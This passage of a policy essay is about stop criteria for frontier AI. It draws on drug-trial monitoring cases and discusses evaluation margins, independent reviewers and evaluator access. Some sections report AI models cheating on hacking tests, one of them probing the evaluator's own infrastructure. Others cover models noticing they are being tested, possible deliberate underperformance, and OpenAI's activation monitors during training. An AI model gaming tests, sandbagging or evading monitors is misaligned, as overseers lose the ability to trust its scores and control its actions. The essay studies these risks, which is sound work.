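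A margin can correct for this if the developer knows how large the shortfall might be. If evaluators miss at most half of the model's ability, they can require a measured rate below 10% instead of 20%, which means a clearing score of 4. Under METR's template, evaluators look for what they might be missing by trying to match the effort of a malicious actor with full access to the model's weights and code. They would train the model to attempt harmful tasks, connect it to useful tools and try setups in which several copies work together. They would also measure how the score changes with more effort. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, evaluators cannot tell how wide the margin should be, and a low score is weak evidence of what the model could do.

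Cheating can make a score too high. AISI monitored models taking its hacking tests, in which they have to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated network. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked tried to cheat some of the time. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems outside the task, and probed the testing software for the answer. When AISI accidentally set an impossible task, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own infrastructure. Asking the models afterwards was an unreliable check because they described their cheating as wrong less than half of the time.

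AISI reads the transcripts by hand before it publishes a score, and believes its published results include no cheating. But it also reports that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and can, in the worst case, invalidate a result.

Evaluators don't need a margin if they can identify the cheating, but the developer should decide in advance whether successes obtained by cheating count. If a model in the 100-task example succeeds 30 times and cheats in five of those, the developer must stop if the five count and may continue if they don't. One reason to exclude them is that the model did not show the skill the task was meant to measure. However, breaking into the testing software is also a hacking skill, which is a reason to count them.

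### When every model scores near the top

Once new models all score close to 100% on a benchmark, it no longer separates them, and the Frontier Model Forum describes developers replacing such tests with harder variants or new tasks. This saturation hardly matters when a developer uses an easy test to clear weak models, because a model that fails it probably lacks the ability. But a test on which every current model scores 95% can't clear any of them or show which ones are dangerous.

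When a harder test replaces the old one, the old threshold no longer applies, and adding a margin to it does not fix this. A model that could do 20% of the old tasks might do 2% of the harder ones, or none. To keep the stopping rule's meaning, the developer has to give both tests to the same models and work out which new score corresponds to the old limit. It should do this before the next model is ready.

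### What a benchmark misses: the laboratory trial

Even a fresh, well-run benchmark measures only a proxy for harm. In biology the proxy is usually a written test, and by 2025 the best models outperformed experts on several of these tests. But making a virus also takes practical laboratory skill, and a written test can't show how much a chatbot helps someone who has never worked in a lab.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. The trial recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. In 39 four-hour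 sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI cutting people's chances of success by three-quarters or more than doubling them.

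The trial was meant to be more precise. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and about 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the work was much harder than they or their advisers had thought. With so few people finishing, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, from a 6.6% success rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%. A developer that had promised to halt if AI tripled a novice's odds would have missed a real tripling about one time in four.

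By the standard formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to detect a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% with the planned 90% power. The trial already used more than 22,000 hours of people's time, and by the time its results came out in February 2026, the companies had replaced the models it tested.

Other measures pointed to a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues decided on this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. Together, the results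 are fairly good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 and weak evidence against a doubling.

The researchers registered the main outcome before the participants began. They later changed the statistical test because so few people had finished. They also lowered the threshold for success in the virus task to match what their own staff could achieve with the supplies provided. They made both changes before they knew who had used AI, so they could not have chosen them to favour either group.

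The trial also showed that bottleneck assessments can misjudge which steps are hard. Growing cells was expected to be a bottleneck because people traditionally learn it in person from an expert, yet more than half of the internet group taught themselves. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder than expected. A developer that had cleared its model because it couldn't teach cell culture would have based that decision on the wrong step.

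A wider margin on a written benchmark cannot close this gap, because nobody knows how a score translates into success in the laboratory. The scores overstated how much the models helped in this trial, but they could understate it for other people. Hong and colleagues note that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, that more practised users might do better, and that their result should not be used as a worst-case estimate. Until somebody repeats such a trial with current models, a low benchmark score on a skill that an attacker needs is reassuring, and a high one is mainly a reason to run a more realistic test.

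### When the model knows it is a test

Every calculation above also assumes that the model tries to succeed. A model that recognised a dangerous-capability evaluation could fail on purpose, perhaps because it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions.

Models now often consider whether they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) presents findings on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to 凤凰网科技, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

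A model can suspect it is being tested without behaving differently, and the evidence on whether its behaviour changes is mixed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) also cites Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, in which signals inside the model linked its awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic did not report how much those choices changed the results, or in which direction.

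*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that found a large effect on the closely related Fable 5.2. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a task designed to elicit one, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour. The same mention lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single kind of task.

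*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test did not significantly change its score, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, raising or lowering the score depending on whether the description was correct.

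These experiments measure how models choose to behave, whereas a capability test measures what they can do, and none of the experiments shows a model hiding a dangerous skill. But they show that a score can depend on what the model believes about the test. The shift was four points in one version of Fable and 27 in the next, and in OpenAI's study its direction depended on the model's guess about the test's purpose, so evaluators can't allow for it with a fixed correction. A model that could deliberately fail could also produce any score, including one below the widest margin.

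If a model might deliberately underperform, a low score doesn't show that it lacks the capability. A high score is still some evidence of danger, because a model can't easily fake breaking into a network. A developer that wants to rely on a low score therefore needs separate evidence that the model was trying. Training the model directly on the tasks, which METR's template already suggests as a form of elicitation, might provide some, since a model hiding its ability would have to keep failing while the training rewarded success.

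### What an evaluation report has to disclose

An outsider can check very little of this from a score alone. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1.

Several of them cover the weak points of a numerical rule. A report should state which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether the developer chose those scores before or after running the test. It should identify the exact version of the model, the active safety measures and the elicitation methods. It should give the number of tasks, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the result. The developer should also describe what evidence would prove its overall conclusions wrong and say whether it registered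 those conditions in advance. It should report how long its staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed.

In the standard's worked example, a developer has registered a cutoff of 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A science undergraduate would score 60%, so a lower score is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill. A higher score is only slight evidence that the model has that skill, so it leads to more testing. The developer therefore has a numerical rule for clearing the model but none for stopping it, which is about as much as such a benchmark can support.

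McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave dangerous details out of the public report if an independent body, such as a government institute, confirms it has seen them. They also stress that STREAM grades the reporting and not the test, so a developer could get a perfect score for an honest account of a bad evaluation. The first version does not fully cover trials with human participants like the one by Hong and colleagues. But STREAM would make the most tempting abuse riskier, because a developer that ran the 100-task test five times and published only the best result would have to lie about the number of runs.

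## What should be done when the result is ambiguous?

A model that scores 20 on the 100-task test has neither passed nor triggered a stop, and many real results will be similarly ambiguous. Committees that monitor drug trials often face the same problem, because a drug can look dangerous well before the numbers reach a stopping boundary. Without stopping the whole trial, they can ask hospitals for missing data, bring the next meeting forward, check whether related outcomes point the same way, end one arm, or have the sponsor warn the participants. The monitoring boards of two large American trials sponsored by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute used all of these measures between them.

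### CAST: three deaths against nineteen

Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors believed that suppressing these beats with drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in June 1987 to test three of these drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) against placebo.

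The investigators had designed the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial mainly to detect a benefit. The monitoring board met before the first patient enrolled and added a boundary for harm, as DeMets and Friedman describe in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The board called this boundary advisory because it did not want to be obliged to act if the results crossed it.

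In September 1988 the board saw its first results, with the groups labelled only X and Y. In group X, 3 of 576 patients had died suddenly, compared with 19 of 571 in group Y. The formula from the invented heart trial gives a z of 16/√22, or about 3.4. The board chose not to find out which group was taking the drugs. The 22 deaths were about 5% of the number expected in the trial, and the trial was meant to study long-term use, so the board made no recommendation and planned to meet again in six months.

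DeMets and Friedman note that these results had crossed the advisory boundary, but hospitals had not yet reported all their deaths. The complete count for September was 10 deaths against 22, which lowers z to about 2.1 and would not have crossed the boundary. If the board had stopped the trial that month, the late reports would have weakened the evidence for its decision.

The trial's coordinating centre kept checking the data every month, and in late January 1989 it told the sponsor that the gap had widened. The board learned which patients were taking the drugs on a March 2 conference call. It asked the staff to verify the treatment codes and search the hospitals for unreported deaths. The search covered both groups, so it could have weakened the case against the drugs as easily as strengthened it.

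When the board met in April, 33 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died suddenly, compared with 9 taking the matching placebos. Counting deaths from all causes, 56 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 22 on the placebos. The board recommended dropping both drugs, and the sponsor learned of the recommendation the same day. At least 11 more patients on the trial's drugs had died suddenly since September.

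Few patients on moricizine had died, and the results slightly favored it, so the board let that arm continue. The investigators redesigned it to include a placebo comparison during the first two weeks of treatment, which the original trial had lacked. By April 1991, 12 patients had died suddenly on moricizine in those two weeks, compared with 3 on placebo. The difference was again short of the boundary, but this time the board immediately asked which group was which and arranged to meet in three months. By July the count was 15 to 3, and the chance that the main study would show a benefit had fallen below 10%, so the board ended the trial.

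### The Women's Health Initiative: warning participants and waiting

The Women's Health Initiative tested whether hormones taken after menopause prevent heart disease. In one of its trials, 16,608 women took either estrogen plus progestin or a placebo. Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials*, describe how the trials' monitoring board prepared for mixed results. Statisticians invented sets of interim data, some with more benefit or harm than expected, and asked each board member whether they would stop the trial, continue it or remain undecided. They then based the monitoring plan on the answers.

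Under that plan, the board would consider stopping for harm if any one disease crossed its boundary and a "global index" also indicated harm. The index recorded each woman's first serious event from a list that the statisticians had fixed in advance, so nobody could later add or remove diseases to suit the results.

The designers had expected the hormones to act slowly, so their statistics gave little weight to early differences. In 1998 a different hormone trial reported extra heart disease in the first year of treatment, and the Initiative's own data looked similar. The board asked to see unweighted statistics as well. By early 2000 these showed increases in heart disease, stroke and blood clots in the lungs that were significant by the usual cut-off of 1.96, though no disease had crossed its stricter boundary.

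Wittes, Barrett-Connor and colleagues (2007) recall in *Monitoring the randomized trials of the Women's Health Initiative* that the monitoring board spent several years deliberating over unexpected harm to the heart and blood vessels. The board recommended telling the women about the early risks, and repeated the recommendation in 2001. The investigators sent the warnings without figures so that no participant would learn which treatment she was taking, and the trial continued.

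These were the results at the end of February 2002:

| Outcome | Hormones (8,506 women) | Placebo (8,102 women) | Weighted z towards harm | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 160 | 116 | 3.19 | 2.32 |
| Heart disease | 160 | 119 | 1.23 | 3.25 |
| Stroke | 120 | 80 | 2.33 | 3.25 |
| Clots in the lungs | 66 | 31 | 2.17 | 3.25 |
| Any event in the global index | 713 | 592 | 1.62 | 1.00 |

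Women taking the hormones had fewer hip fractures (42 against 61) and fewer colorectal cancers (41 against 63), and total deaths were about equal. But breast cancer and the index had both crossed their boundaries. The statisticians used the eight weeks before the board's next meeting to add two more months of data. The z-score for breast cancer fell to 2.92, still over the boundary. On May 31 the board recommended stopping, and the institute's director accepted the recommendation at the meeting.

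A near miss can depend heavily on the choice of statistic. For example, without the weighting, the z-score for lung clots was 3.23, just short of the boundary of 3.25.

A parallel trial of estrogen alone was harder to judge. By November 2003, 144 women on estrogen had had strokes, compared with 106 on placebo. The z-score was 2.54, short of the boundary of 2.79. But fewer women on estrogen had breast cancer, and the number who had had an event counted in the index was 623 in both groups. The board could not agree on whether to continue. The institute appointed a separate committee to review the results, and stopped the trial in February 2004. A developer should decide in advance what will happen if its reviewers are split.

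### Two trials that did not pause in time

When researchers first give a drug to people, one bad reaction may be the only warning, whereas each death in a trial with thousands of patients adds only a little evidence.

On March 13, 2006, six healthy men at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London, received TGN1412, a drug that acts on the immune system. The staff dosed them about ten minutes apart, so all six had received the drug before anyone could see how the first man reacted. According to *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*, all six had multiorgan failure. They survived on life support, but one lost his toes and some of his fingers, NZ Herald reported.

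The British medicines regulator at first blamed the drug, not the design of the trial. Joe Collier, a professor of medicines policy, rejected this in *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*, arguing that dosing one man at a time could have spared some of the others. The government's expert group, led by Gordon Duff, similarly advised giving the first dose of a high-risk drug to one person and then waiting long enough for a reaction to develop, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. In 2007 the European Medicines Agency issued a guideline on reducing risk in first-in-human trials.

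Nine years later, the French company Biotrial had a clear warning and carried on. It was testing BIA 10-2474 for the Portuguese drugmaker Bial in Rennes. Hawkes (2016), in *French drug trial had three major failings, says initial report*, and Outsourcing-Pharma's *Biotrial criticised over fatal Phase I study by France's social affairs inspectorate* (2016) give the sequence:

- **January 7, 2016:** a 49-year-old volunteer received a dose.
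- **January 10:** he went to hospital in the evening.
- **January 11:** Biotrial gave the other volunteers their next dose in the morning.
- **January 14:** the companies informed the health authorities.

The man died within days, and five other volunteers went to hospital. In its report, the French social affairs inspectorate did not fault the authorisation of the trial but criticised what happened after the first man fell ill (IGAS, 2016). Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that Biotrial had not kept properly informed about his condition and had not formally told the other volunteers, who therefore could not give informed consent to another dose.

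No clear rule required Biotrial to withhold the January 11 doses until it knew what was wrong. In 2017, the European Medicines Agency revised its guideline to call for such rules. Under the revised guideline, dosing should stop if even one volunteer has a serious reaction that is at least possibly due to the drug. The important change for ambiguous cases is that researchers do not have to establish the cause first.

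### How likely must the danger be?

Delaying a dose by a day costs very little, and giving it may kill someone, so a small chance of danger is enough to justify waiting. A simple formula makes this exact. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C the cost of a needless halt, and L the loss from missing a real danger. Continuing has an expected loss of p × L, and halting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. Halting is therefore better when

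p > C / (C + L)

If L is 99 times C, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. A developer that sees a 2% chance that the model is dangerous should therefore halt, even though the model is probably safe.

People who accept this formula can still disagree widely about when to stop, because there is no agreed value for L. Suppose a halt costs $1 billion and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Someone who thinks a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe gets an L of $100 billion and a cut-off of about 1%, while someone who puts that chance at 0.1% gets an L of $1 billion and a cut-off of 50%.

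They may also disagree about p, since a test score is not a probability of danger. Suppose a model's true success rate must be either 10%, which is safe, or 25%, which is dangerous, and it scores 16 out of 100. A safe model is about twice as likely as a dangerous one to get this score. If the developer put the chance of danger at 5% before the test, it should now put it at 2.7%, and with a 1% cut-off it should halt. If it started at 1%, it should now put the chance at 0.5% and continue. The stop criterion should therefore include both the cut-off and the starting estimate.

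The formula also assigns each halt the same cost, regardless of how many came before it. A two-week pause might be an inconvenience the first time, but a developer that paused every month would lose customers and staff, and its engineers might stop taking the alarms seriously. If nobody learns anything during a halt, p will not change, so applying the formula will keep leading to more halts.

For this reason, the best response to a middling result is usually a short pause to run a test that can settle the question. If the pause does a hundredth as much harm as a full halt, and L is still 99C, the cut-off falls from 1% to about 0.01%. The calculation assumes that the test gives the right answer, and a poor test would justify much less confidence. CAST's board made a similar choice in March 1989, when it spent six weeks checking the data before acting. Its patients kept taking the drugs in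 the meantime, whereas a developer can usually stop the risky activity while it checks.

### Acting as if the threshold were crossed

When AI developers cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, they mostly apply the safeguards for that threshold by default, instead of basing the decision on a probability.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which were meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out, as it had for every earlier model. Part of its evidence was a small trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. The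 company added filters that blocked dangerous requests about weapons, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the system as High for biology and chemistry, although it said it lacked definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Earlier that year, the company had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help, according to several of its biology tests.

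OpenAI extended this caution to cybersecurity in December. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* that the company was assuming its new models could reach the "High" level. The evidence was a steep rise in success on capture-the-flag exercises, hacking tests like the ones AISI runs, from 27% in August to 76% in November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*.

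The trial evidence does not settle whether the biology ratings were false alarms. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit to novices, but it was too imprecise to exclude an effect as large as the one in Anthropic's planning exercise. The two trials also measured different skills, and someone can write a much better plan with a model's help and still fail to grow cells. Neither company had waited for such evidence, which arrived only after people had been using the models for months.

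### Thirty minutes to dismiss an alarm

In August 2026 OpenAI applied the same default to events during training and testing, where a decision may be needed within the hour. OpenAI describes simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to slower, more capable automated investigators. These examine the model's tool use and whatever reasoning they can read. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting the activity.

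If the monitors find that a model has probably breached a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The teams then have 30 minutes to determine conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under a comparable rule at Rennes, the January 11 doses would have been withheld unless doctors could show that the drug had not made the first man ill.

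The rule applies to reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After its warning about Astra, OpenAI required monitoring whenever that model used tools, including when staff used it for ordinary work.

Even if everyone meets both time limits, a model could keep running for an hour after the monitors first notice a problem. That is a long time for a program that can attack other computers. In September, the staff took far longer than the rule allowed. The rule also sets a deadline for pausing a job but no standard for restarting it.

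### Too many alarms, or labels that stop nothing

Such a default could produce constant false alarms. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 monitored jobs a day and one of them breaks out. The monitor catches it but also flags 0.1% of the harmless jobs, so staff get about 11 alerts a day, ten of them false. If they can dismiss nine of those ten within half an hour, the developer needlessly pauses one job a day, which is a minor disruption. If the monitor instead flags 1% of the harmless jobs, there will be about 100 false alerts a day. Staff will then either pause dozens of jobs or, more dangerously, start dismissing alerts without checking them properly.

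The precautionary default works better for capabilities that are improving quickly. OpenAI's warning about Astra looked uncertain in August, and by September 1 OpenAI had gathered enough evidence to confirm it. When scores nearly triple in three months, a company that applies safeguards too early for one model may have them ready for the next. For a capability that is improving slowly, the same policy could leave legitimate researchers facing filters for years because nobody can prove that a model lacks it. A precautionary rating should therefore come with a review date and a description of the evidence that would justify lifting it.

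The other objection is that the label changes the safeguards but never stops anything. This objection had some force in 2025. Anthropic activated ASL-3 on the day it released Opus 4, and OpenAI announced the High rating for ChatGPT agent at its launch. Both companies had the safeguards ready, so they could treat the model as dangerous and still sell it. That is acceptable if the safeguards work, since the threshold is meant to prevent harm. But neither case tested whether the company would stop when its safeguards were not ready.

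Astra was a better test, and OpenAI did hold back part of the work on it, but the default applied only after the company decided that the question was open. Several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) in July that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to show that OpenAI's models had already reached Critical, although OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, only High. A single successful attack does not prove that a model can break into many hardened systems, which one version of the Critical threshold requires. But if OpenAI must rule the capability out, the attack is a strong reason to ask for proof that its models lack it.

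Companies can also look at the same kind of evidence and disagree about whether safeguards are enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. That position is reasonable only if somebody checks that the safeguards are running, as the gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors showed.

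A developer can specify in its stop criterion what happens after an ambiguous result. It would confine the model to an isolated environment while evaluators run one larger test on new tasks, with a deadline of perhaps a week. A second test gives a dangerous model another chance to pass, so the developer should split the allowed 5% chance of wrongly clearing such a model between the two tests. This lowers the highest score that clears the model on the first test from 13 to 12. If the result is still ambiguous at the deadline, the developer would treat the threshold as crossed, and work on the model would stay stopped until the safeguards for that level were running and tested.

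## Who should review the decision, and how can they be kept independent?

Someone has to decide whether a score is ambiguous, and later whether the safeguards are good enough for work to restart. If a developer's executives decide alone, they are judging a product they have spent a great deal to build, and even a carefully written criterion leaves room for interpretation. Drug companies have the same conflict of interest, which is why outsiders review their interim trial results.

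### Who may sit on a data monitoring committee

The FDA advises sponsors to keep their own employees and the doctors who treat trial patients off the committee, along with anyone whose finances the result could substantially affect. Shares in the sponsor can create a conflict, and so can shares in a rival, which might rise if the drug failed. Some conflicts don't involve money. A professor who has championed the drug for ten years has a reputation to protect, and a close friend of the lead investigator may not want to end the friend's trial.

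The sponsor usually chooses and pays the members, so the FDA concedes that few committees are entirely independent. But members receive the same fee whether they vote to stop or to continue, so the fee is much less worrying than owning shares.

Keeping a trial's interim data secret prevents leaks as well as interference by the sponsor. If doctors learned that patients on the drug were doing better, they might refuse to let their own patients risk getting the placebo, and people at the company could trade on the news.

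The sponsor decides whether to follow the committee's recommendation, because it is legally responsible for the trial and may know things the committee doesn't, such as a fault in one batch of the drug. The committee's advice still has force, because if the sponsor rejects a safety warning, the FDA can order it to stop giving patients the drug (a clinical hold), and the ethics boards that approved the trial can withdraw their approval.

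### VIGOR: a chair with shares in the sponsor

The VIGOR trial tested whether rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, caused fewer ulcers and stomach bleeds than an older painkiller, naproxen. About 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took part between January 1999 and early 2000, half on each drug.

NPR later reported that by November 1, 1999, 79 patients on rofecoxib had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen. The formula from the invented heart trial gives a z of 38/√120, or about 3.5, which would cross even Haybittle and Peto's bar of 3. The committee described the trend in its minutes as "disconcerting" but noted that the number of events was small. It voted to continue the trial and meet again in a month. In December the risk on rofecoxib was still about double that on naproxen, and the committee again voted to continue, but it wanted Merck to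 produce a plan for analyzing the heart data before the trial ended.

There were reasons to continue the trial. Rofecoxib was roughly halving serious stomach problems, and the trial had only a few months left. Naproxen might also have been protecting the heart, in which case rofecoxib could be harmless, but naproxen would have had to prevent nearly half of the deaths and heart problems to explain the whole gap. Aspirin, the standard drug for protecting the heart, prevents about a quarter of heart attacks, strokes and similar events in high-risk patients.

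In February 2000, the committee's chair disclosed that he and his wife owned about $73,000 of Merck stock. The next month he agreed to consult for Merck for 12 days over two years at $5,000 a day, $60,000 in all. When Merck later withdrew the drug, its shares fell by more than a quarter in a day, a loss of roughly $20,000 on $73,000 of stock. The consulting contract was therefore probably the larger interest, and a rule covering only shares would not have applied to it.

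There is no evidence that the money changed the chair's vote, and he was one of several members. But the decision was a close judgment about an ambiguous result, and in such cases outsiders have to rely on reviewers having no stake in the outcome.

Merck also controlled how the heart results were counted. It stopped counting heart events about a month before stomach events, and three heart attacks among rofecoxib patients occurred in between. The published paper therefore reported 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib instead of 20, compared with 4 on naproxen. Merck kept selling the drug until September 2004, when a placebo-controlled trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

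### AstraZeneca: a committee that objected in public

On March 22, 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective at preventing symptomatic illness in a trial of more than 32,000 people, mostly in the United States. The figure was based on 141 cases. The trial's monitoring committee had seen newer data, and that day it wrote to the company and to the government agencies backing the trial. According to press reports, the committee estimated the vaccine's efficacy at 69% to 74% and thought the company had chosen outdated and potentially misleading figures.

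Shortly after midnight, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which had set up the committee, made the concern public. AstraZeneca answered that its number came from a preplanned interim analysis with a cutoff of February 17. Two days later, the company published an updated figure of 76%, based on 190 cases.

The difference of three percentage points mattered little to anyone deciding whether to get vaccinated, but the episode is important because AstraZeneca had followed a plan and could still give an incomplete picture by choosing which results to announce. The committee could catch this because it had the current data, and it could act because it reported to a government agency as well as to the company. Many committees have no outside agency to report to, and one of the charters that Eckstein and colleagues read forbade going public.

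### Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers

Anthropic's policy has the most detailed rules that any frontier developer has published for choosing external reviewers. Reviewers must have significant experience with dangerous-capability evaluations, including the ways such tests can mislead. The reviewing organisation, the people who do the review and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and their superiors also must not be relatives, romantic partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic consults its board on the choice, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve it.

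The policy also rules out teams that rely wholly on repeat work from Anthropic and its peers for their income and standing. This is stricter than most trial rules, and it needs to be, because reviewers who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism.

Anthropic sends the reviewer its risk report within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. In the reviewer's copy, Anthropic may redact only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer examines whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, and whether the redactions in the public version are justified. Reviewers must not disclose confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

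These rules are good, but they are compulsory only for "significantly redacted" reports on models that Anthropic has concluded cross its automated-research threshold. A report is significantly redacted if an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully assess its conclusions from the public version. The trust can also ask for a review at any time.

The redaction condition is reasonable, since readers of a nearly complete report can criticize it themselves. As a safeguard, the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each decide that a report meets the condition. The threshold condition is weaker because Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, which is one of the main questions a reviewer would examine. A company that wrongly concluded that its models were below the threshold would not have to let a reviewer check.

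### Six evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei promised to go beyond the policy by giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished models. On September 29, Anthropic also signed the White House accord, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge alone would allow a company to hire a reviewer who sees very little and publishes nothing.

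Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit, had started work under the new arrangement. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), published on the French site Clubic, reported that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive details but cannot veto the publication of their conclusions.

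Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Unlike the other two, Accenture has a commercial reason to want Anthropic's models to look safe, because it agreed in December 2025 to partner with Anthropic to sell businesses services built on them. Anthropic's announcement says evaluators should not hold equity in the developer they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but a drug trial would be unlikely to accept a committee member who also sold the drug.

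### How much can an evaluator see in ten days?

Before October, outside evaluators usually worked with much less. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators typically get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AISI, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

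Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level send the model questions and read its answers. At the middle level, they also get a partial view of its internal workings and substantial information about how the developer built and tested it. At the highest, they can inspect everything and train the model further themselves. The paper suggests the highest level when a release decision depends on the evaluation, as it does under a stop criterion. An outsider who can't train the model can't run the strongest check for whether it is hiding an ability.

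METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, falls between the lowest and middle levels. METR had ten business days to question the model and read its reasoning (METR, 2026). Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final version. The access was generous by earlier standards, but most of the evidence came from the model's developer, and METR called its assessment preliminary.

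### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had already shown that it would criticize Anthropic. In May, it reviewed Anthropic's argument, in the February risk report, that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

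The August 2026 report covered Anthropic's models as of July 15, including the unreleased Model 2. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). METR reviewed two parts of the report under very different conditions.

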